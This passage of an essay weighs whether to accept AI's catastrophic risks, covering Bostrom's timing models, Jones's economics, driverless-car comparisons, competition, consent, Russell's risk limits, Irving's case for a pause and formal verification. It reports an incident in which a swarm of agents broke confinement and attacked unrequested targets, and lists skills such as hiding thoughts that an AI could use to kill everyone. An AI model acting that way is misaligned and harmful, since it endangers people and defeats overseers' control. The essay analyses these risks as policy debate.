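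The case for caution in these models depends on AI mainly making people richer. Jones finds that very large risks can become worth taking if AI also makes people live much longer. Extra years of life offset lost years directly, and they lose value more slowly than extra money does. Bostrom's high limits and the economists' low ones therefore conflict less than they appear to. Someone who expects AI to bring cheap goods but few medical breakthroughs should accept far less risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

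Jones's first model also leaves out the growth people would enjoy without AI. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extends the model to include this growth, which makes a gamble on AI less attractive because people have more to lose. Houlden also adds the option of pausing to improve safety. According to a correction of August 2025, an error in the code had affected these results, and some pause is best for certain parameter values.

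People can also pay to reduce the risk before deciding whether to accept it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if benefits to future generations are ignored. For comparison, Jones's March 2025 draft estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

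### People who do not yet exist

Bostrom's models count only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. The models therefore include the remaining years of life that everyone alive would lose to extinction, but not the loss of all later generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this omission is indefensible. He points out in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's own earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters enormously. In 2003 Bostrom argued that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

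Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that its implications are worth working out. According to a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, anyone looking for the best date overall would have to consider other important factors. Häggström expected this defence and calls it a "motte-and-bailey tactic". He thinks Bostrom can make a striking case for speed and then, when challenged, say he was only working through one set of assumptions. I think this complaint is partly fair, because a slogan about moving swiftly will reach more people than the caveats.

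Counting only living people is less strange as a guide to public policy. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base catastrophe policy on longtermism, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. But they also find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. So even a government that leaves out future generations should take the risk seriously.

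Even modest concern for later generations changes Bostrom's results considerably. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. In the example with a starting risk of 50% and 5% yearly progress, the purely self-interested choice was to launch after nine years, at a 32% risk of extinction. With the 10% sacrifice, people could wait about 22 years to launch, which would halve the risk to about 16% and still leave them a life expectancy of nearly 700 years, according to the model.

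Another reader compared two policies with the same life expectancy. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years of life. The second is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second policy monstrous, even though, unlike the first, it is sure to leave some people to carry on the human race.

Bostrom answered that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. He also noted that the second policy produces extremely unequal outcomes. These are reasonable points, but both appeal to something other than life expectancy, so his critics can appeal to other considerations too.

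Some readers objected that the models treat death as the worst possible outcome. A badly aligned superintelligence, or a well-aligned one controlled by a tyrant, might leave people alive in terrible conditions. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Readers also complained that Bostrom says too little about other ways to live longer. He does say that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. The omission matters because the surgery analogy assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Researchers might get much of the medical benefit from specialised AI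 tools that never act autonomously, which would make the extra benefit of superintelligence smaller.

### Safer than a human driver

For driverless cars, the argument for accepting risk has a much firmer baseline, because people already know how often human drivers kill. In the RAND Corporation study *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated road deaths in 500 possible futures, varying factors such as how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve. Over the long run, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in every future, by more than half a million in some cases. Over the shorter run, it saved more lives in nearly all of them.

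Suppose, as a simplified example, that human drivers cause 10,000 deaths a year in some country, and every car could become driverless overnight. Releasing cars that are 10% safer would save 1,000 lives a year. If engineers need ten years to make the cars 90% safer, waiting for them would mean 10,000 more deaths, and more still if the cars released early would have improved in the meantime. Early release may also speed up the improvement, since engineers learn from what happens on real roads.

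Waiting would save lives mainly if early release slowed later progress. People may be less forgiving of deaths caused by machines, and a few shocking crashes could lead to a ban or put buyers off. In the example, suppose a scandal delays the much safer cars by two years. In each of those years, 8,000 more people die because the cars on the road are 10% safer instead of 90% safer. Those 16,000 deaths outnumber the 10,000 lives that early release saved. A cautious policy could therefore be right even for someone who cares only about the number of deaths. But the argument depends on a prediction about public reaction, and a regulator would need some evidence for it.

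The average human driver is also a slightly misleading standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober and careful driver who switches to a car that is 10% safer than average may be more likely to crash. And the argument assumes that regulators can tell when a car is 10% safer, which is hard to establish from crash records before many of the cars are on the road.

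This argument is hard to extend to the most powerful AI systems. Regulators could compare an AI that gives medical advice with human doctors, and its mistakes would mostly affect one patient at a time. No human has done the job of a superintelligence, so there is no human failure rate to compare it with. Bostrom instead uses ordinary mortality as his baseline, which is sensible for measuring what people lose by waiting. But it does not help anyone estimate the chance of catastrophe, whereas regulators can eventually estimate the risk of crashes by counting them.

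### The argument from competition

Some developers also argue that stopping alone would achieve little. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

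The argument for accepting the risk is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals continue, the world still gets the dangerous technology, perhaps a few months later and from people who take less care. The developer also loses the money and access to advanced models that it needs for safety research. On this view, a developer should compare the risk from its own system with the risk that will exist if it stops, since a world without the technology is not one of its options.

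Suppose a careful company's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's would have a 20% chance. If the careful company stops, the risk is 20%. If it continues and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk is 15%, so continuing looks better. But the race may lead both companies to skip safety work. If that raises their risks to 15% and 25%, the average is 20%, the same as if the careful company had stopped. If the race raises the risks any further, the careful company should stop.

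The argument therefore works only if the company really is safer than its rivals and does not speed them up much. Every company has an interest in believing both things about itself. If they all act on these beliefs, the race continues, even though each might have preferred to slow down.

Häggström doubts the judgement of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in particular. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes many dangers from AI but insists that development must go on. Häggström complains that Amodei answers the theoretical case for catastrophe mainly by citing his experience of building AI systems, without explaining what that experience taught him. Outsiders cannot check reasoning that Amodei has not set out, though this does not show that he is wrong.

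Competition also leaves room for some pauses. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. He estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead, so the pause would probably be short. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to pause training and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra show that a company at the frontier can sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals.

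A longer pause would require rivals to stop together. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were closely matched, the two countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. He worries that some parties would cheat, or that a strict global ban would become permanent. Even so, the possibility of an agreement weakens the argument from competition. A company that says it cannot safely stop alone has a reason to press for rules that would stop everyone, and its willingness to do so is a fair test of its sincerity.

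### Consent

Häggström's other main objection is that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models assume they want. He expects that most people, if offered a life of 1,000 years in return for accepting some chance of being killed by AI in 2030, would reject the whole idea, even if the chance were only 1%. A defender of the models could say that these people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he does not favour paternalism that risks killing everyone for their own good.

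The best reply on Bostrom's side is that waiting also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it. An 85-year-old with a terminal illness may want to gamble on a cure, but will die if a healthy majority votes to wait 20 years. Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He thinks governments that give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, should usually favour shorter delays.

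This reply shows that a majority vote would not be fair to everyone, but I do not think it removes the need for consent. A failed launch cannot be reversed for anybody, while a decision to wait can be reversed later for everyone except those who die in the meantime. The patient in Bostrom's analogy also chooses whether to have the operation, and a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient could not justify it by calculating that the operation raised the patient's life expectancy.

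Driverless cars raise a milder form of the same problem, since pedestrians never agreed to share the road with them, but they never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either. If driverless cars make the roads safer for everyone, it is hard to see what pedestrians could reasonably object to. The objection would be stronger if the cars saved many passengers but hit more cyclists, because some people would then be put in more danger to make others safer.

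Growiec and Prettner expect a small number of political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decisions about the most powerful AI systems. These people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for this kind of risk, and they may feel that their rivals leave them no choice. The public would be divided. In Jones's model, poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on much higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A worldwide vote might therefore approve a risk that most people in rich countries would reject.

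## The case for refusing until the risk is shown to be low

People who refuse to accept the risks of AI put the burden of proof on developers, who must show that a dangerous system's risk is low before they deploy it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, points out that aeroplanes and medicines already have to be shown to be low-risk before they can be used. In September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Russell compared merely slowing down to approaching a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he wants "a barrier across the track" that developers may cross only after showing that their system has the necessary safety properties. He thought Amodei was really asking for this too.

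In Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell compares superintelligence to a plane that takes off with everyone in the world on board and never lands. An aircraft maker can first fly a prototype with a few test pilots, but this plane has to work perfectly forever without a test flight. So he would not board unless he was absolutely sure that everyone had done their job.

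### Russell's threshold

Russell also argued to Whitworth that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He did not repeat "per year" for extinction, but Shortform's *The man who wrote the book on AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, gives one in 100 million as a yearly limit. With about 8 billion people alive, that limit corresponds to 80 expected deaths a year.

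The argument requires only that extinction be much worse than a meltdown. Anyone who counted expected deaths would set a far stricter limit. In Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell puts Chernobyl's death toll at around 4,000. Extinction would kill about two million times as many people, so lowering the meltdown limit in proportion would give about one in 20 trillion a year.

Developers don't usually state their odds per year, so we have to convert their figures to compare them with Russell's limit. If the chance of catastrophe over ten years is P and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10). *AI safety warnings finally heard* (Shapshak, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is at least 1.05% a year. The table shows by what factor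 various ten-year odds would exceed Russell's limit.

| Chance over ten years | Yearly risk | Compared with the meltdown limit (1 in 10 million) | Compared with 1 in 100 million | Compared with 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 10,000 times | 100,000 times | 1 million times |
| 10% | 1.05% | 105,000 times | 1.05 million times | 10.5 million times |
| 25% | 2.8% | 280,000 times | 2.8 million times | 28 million times |
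| 70% | 11.3% | 1.1 million times | 11 million times | 113 million times |

Russell told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Measured against his own limits for extinction, those multiples fit a 1% chance of extinction over a decade, a tenth of Hubinger's minimum. They fit a 10% chance only if the lower multiple refers to the meltdown limit and the higher one to the limit of one in 100 million. If Russell meant to compare the developers' odds with his limits for extinction, he understated his case about tenfold.

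In February 2026 Stuart Russell gave a much larger multiple. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million" and that engineers at leading companies had told him the risk was 60 or 70%. Dividing 60 or 70% by the meltdown limit he had just mentioned gives only six or seven million. Dividing total risks of 10% and 50% by one in 100 million gives exactly the published range, but this compares a risk over an unstated period with a yearly limit.

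The conversion is also questionable. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, distinguishes risks best thought of as yearly rates, such as asteroid strikes, from risks attached to a single event. The launch of a superintelligence may well be a single event. If the whole 10% fell in one year, that year's risk would be ten million times Russell's limit.

Whitworth's figures for company heads (25% from Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai) also have problems. He gives no time period for them, and he defines the outcome as catastrophic harm to humanity, which is broader than extinction. They also concern systems more powerful than today's, so they do not show that any current product is a million times too dangerous.

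If Russell's limit is right, none of this makes the developers' systems acceptable. If Hubinger's minimum were a thousand times too high and the true chance over a decade were one in 10,000, the yearly risk would be one in 100,000, still a thousand times Russell's limit. The exact multiples mean little, but the estimates would have to be too high by a factor of about a million for the systems to meet the limit.

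### The limit for igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have set such a limit before, by one account. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who in 1959 recalled a conversation with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. Compton told her he would have stopped if calculations had put the chance above about three in a million. The result was slightly lower, so the work continued.

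Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, wrote in 1976, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Compton died in 1962 without disputing Buck's account, so he probably had some such limit in mind. It is the only documented limit for this danger, but the evidence for it is one second-hand recollection from more than a decade later.

Hubinger's minimum of 10% is more than 33,000 times Compton's limit. Compton also thought the alternative was terrible, but he told Buck that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a chance of ending mankind.

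Physicists later disagreed about risk limits for particle colliders. AI Impacts reports that before an American collider opened in 2000, one group calculated that it had at most a two in 100 million chance of destroying the planet, and called this a "safe and stringent" bound. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, replied that this still implied 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion (10^15) per year, based on accepted limits for radiation, or far less if future generations count. He also wanted society to agree on limits in advance, with advice from experts who had no stake in the experiment.

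The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more permissive. He wrote that he might accept a risk from AI as high as 2% if people would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The risks of 10% and 25% that developers quote would still exceed his limit.

Bethe's denial matters more for AI than the exact number. He could call ignition impossible because physicists understood the relevant reactions well enough to calculate what would happen. The collider physicists could also point to the Moon, which has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray bombardment. AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction and no comparable natural experiment. AI developers might therefore have to wait a very long time to meet a limit that physicists could meet with a few months of calculation.

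### Disputes that may outlast the chance to act

Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, would refuse without setting a risk threshold. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published in TIME on 3 October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim that this figure is precise. He argues that researchers have not settled several of the most fundamental debates about AI, and he does not expect them to do so until it is too late to change course. He wants a pause now because, in his view, waiting for the answers is in effect a decision to continue.

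Irving argues that an AI system would need only four types of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, lists them as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination among many agents. He thinks these are very close to abilities that companies train for on purpose. This similarity makes the danger harder to dismiss as science fiction, but it only shows what AI systems could do. He expects some disputes to stay open, including whether AI systems would use these skills to kill everyone.

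He explained why in an interview with Tom Reed a few months earlier, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. All the evidence on alignment comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. People can usually tell when such a model's work is bad and correct it. Once models are better than their supervisors, the models will increasingly provide the feedback used to train their successors. Irving expects behaviour to change at that point, and no experiment on weaker models can show in which direction.

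His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that researchers had trained mainly to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they also trained it on poetry, it still avoided such statements when answering questions, but this behaviour did not carry over to the new task, and it would readily write horrible racist poems.

Amodei has long taken the opposite view. According to Irving, the two of them debated the question at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, and Amodei argued that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would continue to behave well as developers scaled it up. Irving grants that better models may generalise better. Sparrow is also a single example from about 2022, so it provides little evidence about superintelligence. But Irving and Amodei both have excellent access to the evidence and have still disagreed for about eight years, which makes Irving's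 forecast that the disagreement will not be settled in time more believable.

If experiments on weak models cannot settle the disputes, critics could object that a pause would not settle them either. Irving would use the time for other kinds of research. His new organisation, Resolution, plans to develop mathematical models and scaled-down experiments that imitate the problems of supervising something smarter than oneself. He hopes to show, for example, that one family of training methods works while another runs into a fundamental obstacle, though he does not expect a complete proof of safety. Such results might not transfer to real systems, so researchers might still disagree after the pause, even with better evidence.

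### Refusing to build one kind of agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would refuse only one kind of system, and they do not rest their case on the odds of extinction. They worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they divide AI agents into five levels according to how much the model controls:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still control |
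|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Which tools exist and what they do |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Which functions are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once the agent is running |

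They then collected claims about the benefits and dangers of agents from research papers, product descriptions and news reports, and considered how each would change with the level of autonomy. More autonomy makes agents more useful as assistants, but it also increases the dangers to safety, security and privacy. At the first four levels, developers decide what code an agent can reach, so they can take precautions such as stopping it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent, which writes and runs its own code, can create security breaches that nobody foresaw. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify this risk, and recommend agents that people keep some control over.

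Researchers who make this case cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. The incident shows why a human check is valuable, though the computers were not AI agents and had no power to launch anything.

The paper analysed descriptions and arguments instead of measuring failures, so it cannot show how often agents at each level cause harm. An attack on Hugging Face itself by a swarm of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has since provided some evidence. According to Shapshak, 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. This is the kind of breach the paper warned about. It also exposes a difficulty with the five levels, because OpenAI had meant to confine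 these agents, but an agent that breaks out of its limits has moved itself up to the top level.

The proposal also leaves out many high-stakes systems. A driverless car that runs fixed software does not write new code, so it would not be fully autonomous on this scale even though it can kill people without anyone approving its actions. The proposal does cover artificial general intelligence, calling for people to always keep some control over it if anyone builds it.

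### A ban with conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Whitworth counts 800 signatories, including Russell. Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign, although Altman and Amodei had signed a 2023 letter that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

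The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers without naming a probability. This avoids arguments over whether one in 100 million is the right limit, but doesn't settle how much agreement counts as broad. AI Impacts lists estimates of the chance of doom that range from "roughly certain", from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, to roughly 1%, from two self-described optimists. Researchers who disagree this much are unlikely to reach agreement soon. Those who expect no catastrophe could fairly complain that a determined minority might keep the ban in place for ever.

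The public's consent is a separate condition because scientists have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. This condition resembles the majority approval that Olle Häggström wants before anyone builds superintelligence. A ban on development is also much stricter than a ban on deployment. Signatories who think a system could escape during training or testing have good reason to prefer the stricter ban, since a ban on deployment would take effect too late.

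### Whether opinions can support a threshold

A p(doom) is an opinion, sometimes a very loose one, unlike a nuclear engineer's failure rate. Irving used to say that the risk was between 10% and 90%. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, relaying an interview in the British newspaper the Express, quotes him as saying that he could not narrow the range further and decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. The 60 or 70% that Russell mentions comes from unnamed engineers, and nobody can check how they arrived at it.

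Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that such claims leave the danger undefined. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, exposure (the value of what the hazard could harm), and vulnerability. The exposure is clear enough, since it includes every human life. But "AI" is a vague name for a hazard, and he wonders what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction. To calculate a failure rate, an engineer would need to know which system fails and how.

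These are good reasons not to treat a p(doom) as a measured rate, but a person doesn't need a measured rate to refuse. Under Russell's rule, the developer has to show that the risk is below the limit, and the developer's own estimate of 10% is strong evidence that nobody has shown this. If the estimates are worthless, they can't show that the risk is low either. It hardly matters that Irving chose the middle of his range, because even 10% would exceed every limit mentioned above.

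This reply would rule out almost any new technology unless something limits which dangers it applies to. Anyone can invent a story in which a new technology kills everybody, and its makers could rarely show that the chance was below one in 100 million. No amount of safe operation could demonstrate a risk that small within a human lifetime, so in practice meeting the limit would require something close to proof.

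A sensible rule would require some reason to take a danger seriously before shifting the burden of proof. AI seems to meet this requirement, since many of the people building it take the danger seriously. Expert disagreement is also a reason, though a weaker one. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he joined an AI safety institute's advisory panel because he does not know how worried to be. He notes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

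Gowers's reasoning supports doing more research, which requires little sacrifice. Refusing to deploy requires much more, so it needs a better reason than the mere possibility of disaster. The p(doom) figures can show that the burden of proof is unmet but not by how much, and they are a poor guide to how much society should give up to meet it.

### What the delay would cost

Bostrom stresses that delay also harms people. Irving has reason to take that harm seriously, because he thinks an aligned superintelligence could solve ageing within years or decades. He says in his interview that he would be lying if he denied there was a trade-off, but he prefers more time to "massively rolling the dice".

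He expects a pause to do little economic harm. Businesses have only begun to learn how to use current models, and he thinks they would keep finding better uses for ten years even if nobody trained another one. This is plausible for office work and software but less convincing for a cure for ageing. Today's models may never find one, and productivity gains in offices would not help patients who die during the pause.

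The length of the delay depends heavily on the limit. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, it takes about 350 years to reach Russell's limit of one in 100 million. If it falls by 90% a year, it takes about eight. Someone who accepts Russell's limit therefore has to hope for a theoretical breakthrough, since gradual improvement would leave many generations without the technology. Russell thinks safe superintelligence is possible, but only by a long and difficult path that developers are not taking.

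In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked biologists to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), fearing that they might create deadly germs. Scientists complied even though many disagreed about the danger. After a conference at Asilomar in 1975, most of the work resumed under strict rules, which regulators relaxed over the following decades. In remarks quoted by AI Impacts, Berg later said that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be cautious when they had no data.

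The biologists' example shows that a refusal can end once people learn more. But they resumed work under precautions without proof that the risk was tiny, which Russell's limit would not allow for AI. They could also learn from small experiments in contained laboratories, whereas Irving doubts that researchers can learn enough about large AI systems from small ones.

### Whether refusal only moves the work elsewhere

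If one country refuses, its rivals may carry on. How much this matters depends on the country's share of the world's AI computing power. Joop's *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen*, a Dutch opinion piece, puts the American share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. A European ban would therefore stop little of the work, whereas an American one would stop most of it at first. Companies could then move abroad, and China could build more data centres.

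A government can at least stop its own companies. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after the model's release because of its alarming abilities in cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. The order shows that refusal is legally and practically possible, but a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of whether a government would keep refusing for years while a rival caught up.

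Compton's limit raises the same problem. If an atomic bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, a German bomb would have done so as surely as an American one. Stopping the American project would have saved the world only if the Germans had also stopped or failed. But if the Germans had seen and believed the calculation, they would have had strong reason to stop, because igniting the atmosphere would have killed them too.

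Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop. According to The Straits Times' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he thinks none of them can do so alone, because investors would fire them. Gilman calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but also reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said they would stop if everyone else did. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by continuing even when the others stop. If the two men mean what they say, they are instead in an assurance game, in which each player prefers to stop if they trust the others to stop too.

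An assurance game is much easier to solve, because the players need reliable inspections more than punishments. Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and national leaders, could substantially slow the work. Russell's preferred safeguard is a computer chip that checks whether software is safe to run, though he admits making one will be hard.

But the game has this form only if the players believe the danger is real and shared. A leader who thinks the risk is near zero does better by continuing no matter what the others do, and one such leader with enough computing power could keep the race going. According to NDTV, Russell is disappointed that Donald Trump regards the story about AI's risks as a hoax and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not share Amodei's view.

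## Testing because proof fails on complex systems

Meeting Stuart Russell's limit on extinction risk would require something close to a mathematical proof. Many engineers doubt that anyone can produce such a proof for a complex system acting in the real world. They would rely on tests instead, and keep testing once the system is in use. Russell disagrees. In 2024, he and other researchers proposed that AI systems should come with formal guarantees of safety.

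### A proof small enough to follow

Imagine a delivery robot in a straight corridor that ends in a wall. Every second, its program checks the distance to the wall in whole metres. If the distance is more than one metre, the robot moves forward one metre. Otherwise it stays where it is. The specification is that the distance must never fall below one metre.

An engineer can prove this in two steps. First, the robot starts at least one metre from the wall. Second, no move can bring it closer than one metre. From two metres or more, moving forward by one leaves at least one metre, and from exactly one metre the robot does not move. So the robot never hits the wall, no matter how long the corridor is or how long the program runs. A tester who had watched a thousand safe runs could not rule out a crash on the next one.

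But the proof holds only for the corridor it describes. The specification covers only the wall, so a robot could run over a child's foot and still satisfy it. A rule against harming anyone would cover the foot, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people disagree about borderline cases of harm. Engineers can substitute something measurable, such as a maximum speed at which the robot may touch a person, but a robot that obeys this limit could still slowly pin somebody against the wall. A more capable system is more likely to find such gaps between a measure and its purpose.

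The proof also assumes that one move covers exactly one metre. On a wet floor the robot might slide two metres, so if it started two metres from the wall, it would hit the wall even though its program made no mistake. Engineers could add wet floors to their model, but they would also have to think of slopes, carpets and people who push the robot. NASA's engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Their proofs covered the program's internal logic, but not the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer.

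Even a perfect model needs correct starting facts. Suppose the robot has no sensor and subtracts its moves from a starting distance entered by a person. If that person enters ten metres when the true distance is nine, the robot will make nine moves and hit the wall. Starting facts are much harder to measure when a system acts on people. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. They would infer such facts from data and make cautious allowances for what remains uncertain.

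The last difficulty is size. One robot in a 100-metre corridor has 100 possible positions, but ten robots have 100^10, or 10^20, combinations. Engineers call this state explosion. A clever argument can avoid checking every combination, as the two-step proof does, but somebody has to find it. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026), a computer scientist who spent about twelve years working mainly on formal methods names scale as the usual reason for their limited practical effect.

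### Proofs of kernels and neural networks

The seL4 kernel shows how much work it takes to prove real software correct. According to Donaldson, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C when its developers reported the proof, and the core of the proof was about 165,000 lines long, or 19 for every line of C. Adding one feature took about a person-year of further proof work. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), needed about five lines of proof per line of code. A study of seL4 and other large projects suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, so doubling the statement would quadruple the proof.

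At seL4's ratio of 19 lines of proof per line of code, the 10 million lines of code once expected for Reagan's missile defence would have needed 190 million lines of proof, and more if larger programs need more proof per line.

Neural networks are also hard to verify, because their behaviour depends on learned numbers, called parameters, rather than on a programmer's reasoning that a proof could follow. A verification tool typically calculates bounds on every output the network could give for a range of inputs. If the bounds exclude all the wrong answers, the tool has proved that the network gives none of them anywhere in that range. If the bounds are too loose, the tool can split the range into smaller pieces and try again, but this may take a very long time.

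An annual contest shows the sizes that researchers now attempt. The following examples come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

| Network | Task | Parameters | Numbers in each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Detecting possible aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two small vision transformers | Classifying images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
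| TinyImageNet network | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifying images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The largest network in the contest, VGGNet-16, had 138 million parameters. The tools had to prove that small changes to an image would not change the label the network gave it. Some problems allowed changes to only one pixel, and others to every pixel. Tools don't solve every problem the organisers set, so the largest network on which they completed a proof may have been smaller.

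The vision transformers are closer in design to language models. The researchers who proposed them limited them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. The tools had to prove that a network's label for an image stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Such a proof covers only near-copies of that image, not other pictures of the same object.

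In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used randomised testing library Hypothesis, said that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. He also warned against the common shortcut of treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact. Rounding errors cause real faults in these models, and a proof that ignores rounding cannot rule out those faults.

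The number of possible prompts is another obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only observe a model's answers may, in the worst case, have to try every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10^47 prompts that are just ten words or fragments long. A verifier that examines the network's internal calculations could in principle do better, but it then has to deal with the network's size.

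Researchers have responded by proving more limited claims. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a tool that calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's response to a single prompt has a certain property. This is useful for prompts that people already worry about. Other guarantees for large models apply to a filter around the model, a statistical sample of prompts or a log of the model's actions. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) distinguishes all of these from a guarantee about the network's own worst-case behavior.

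### The disputes of 1979 and 1988

Computer scientists argued about the value of program proofs long before anyone tried to apply them to AI. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published a paper attacking formal verification. (Lipton later sat on the Eastport panel and argued for a decentralised missile defence.) The three said that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for a long and tedious proof about a payroll program.

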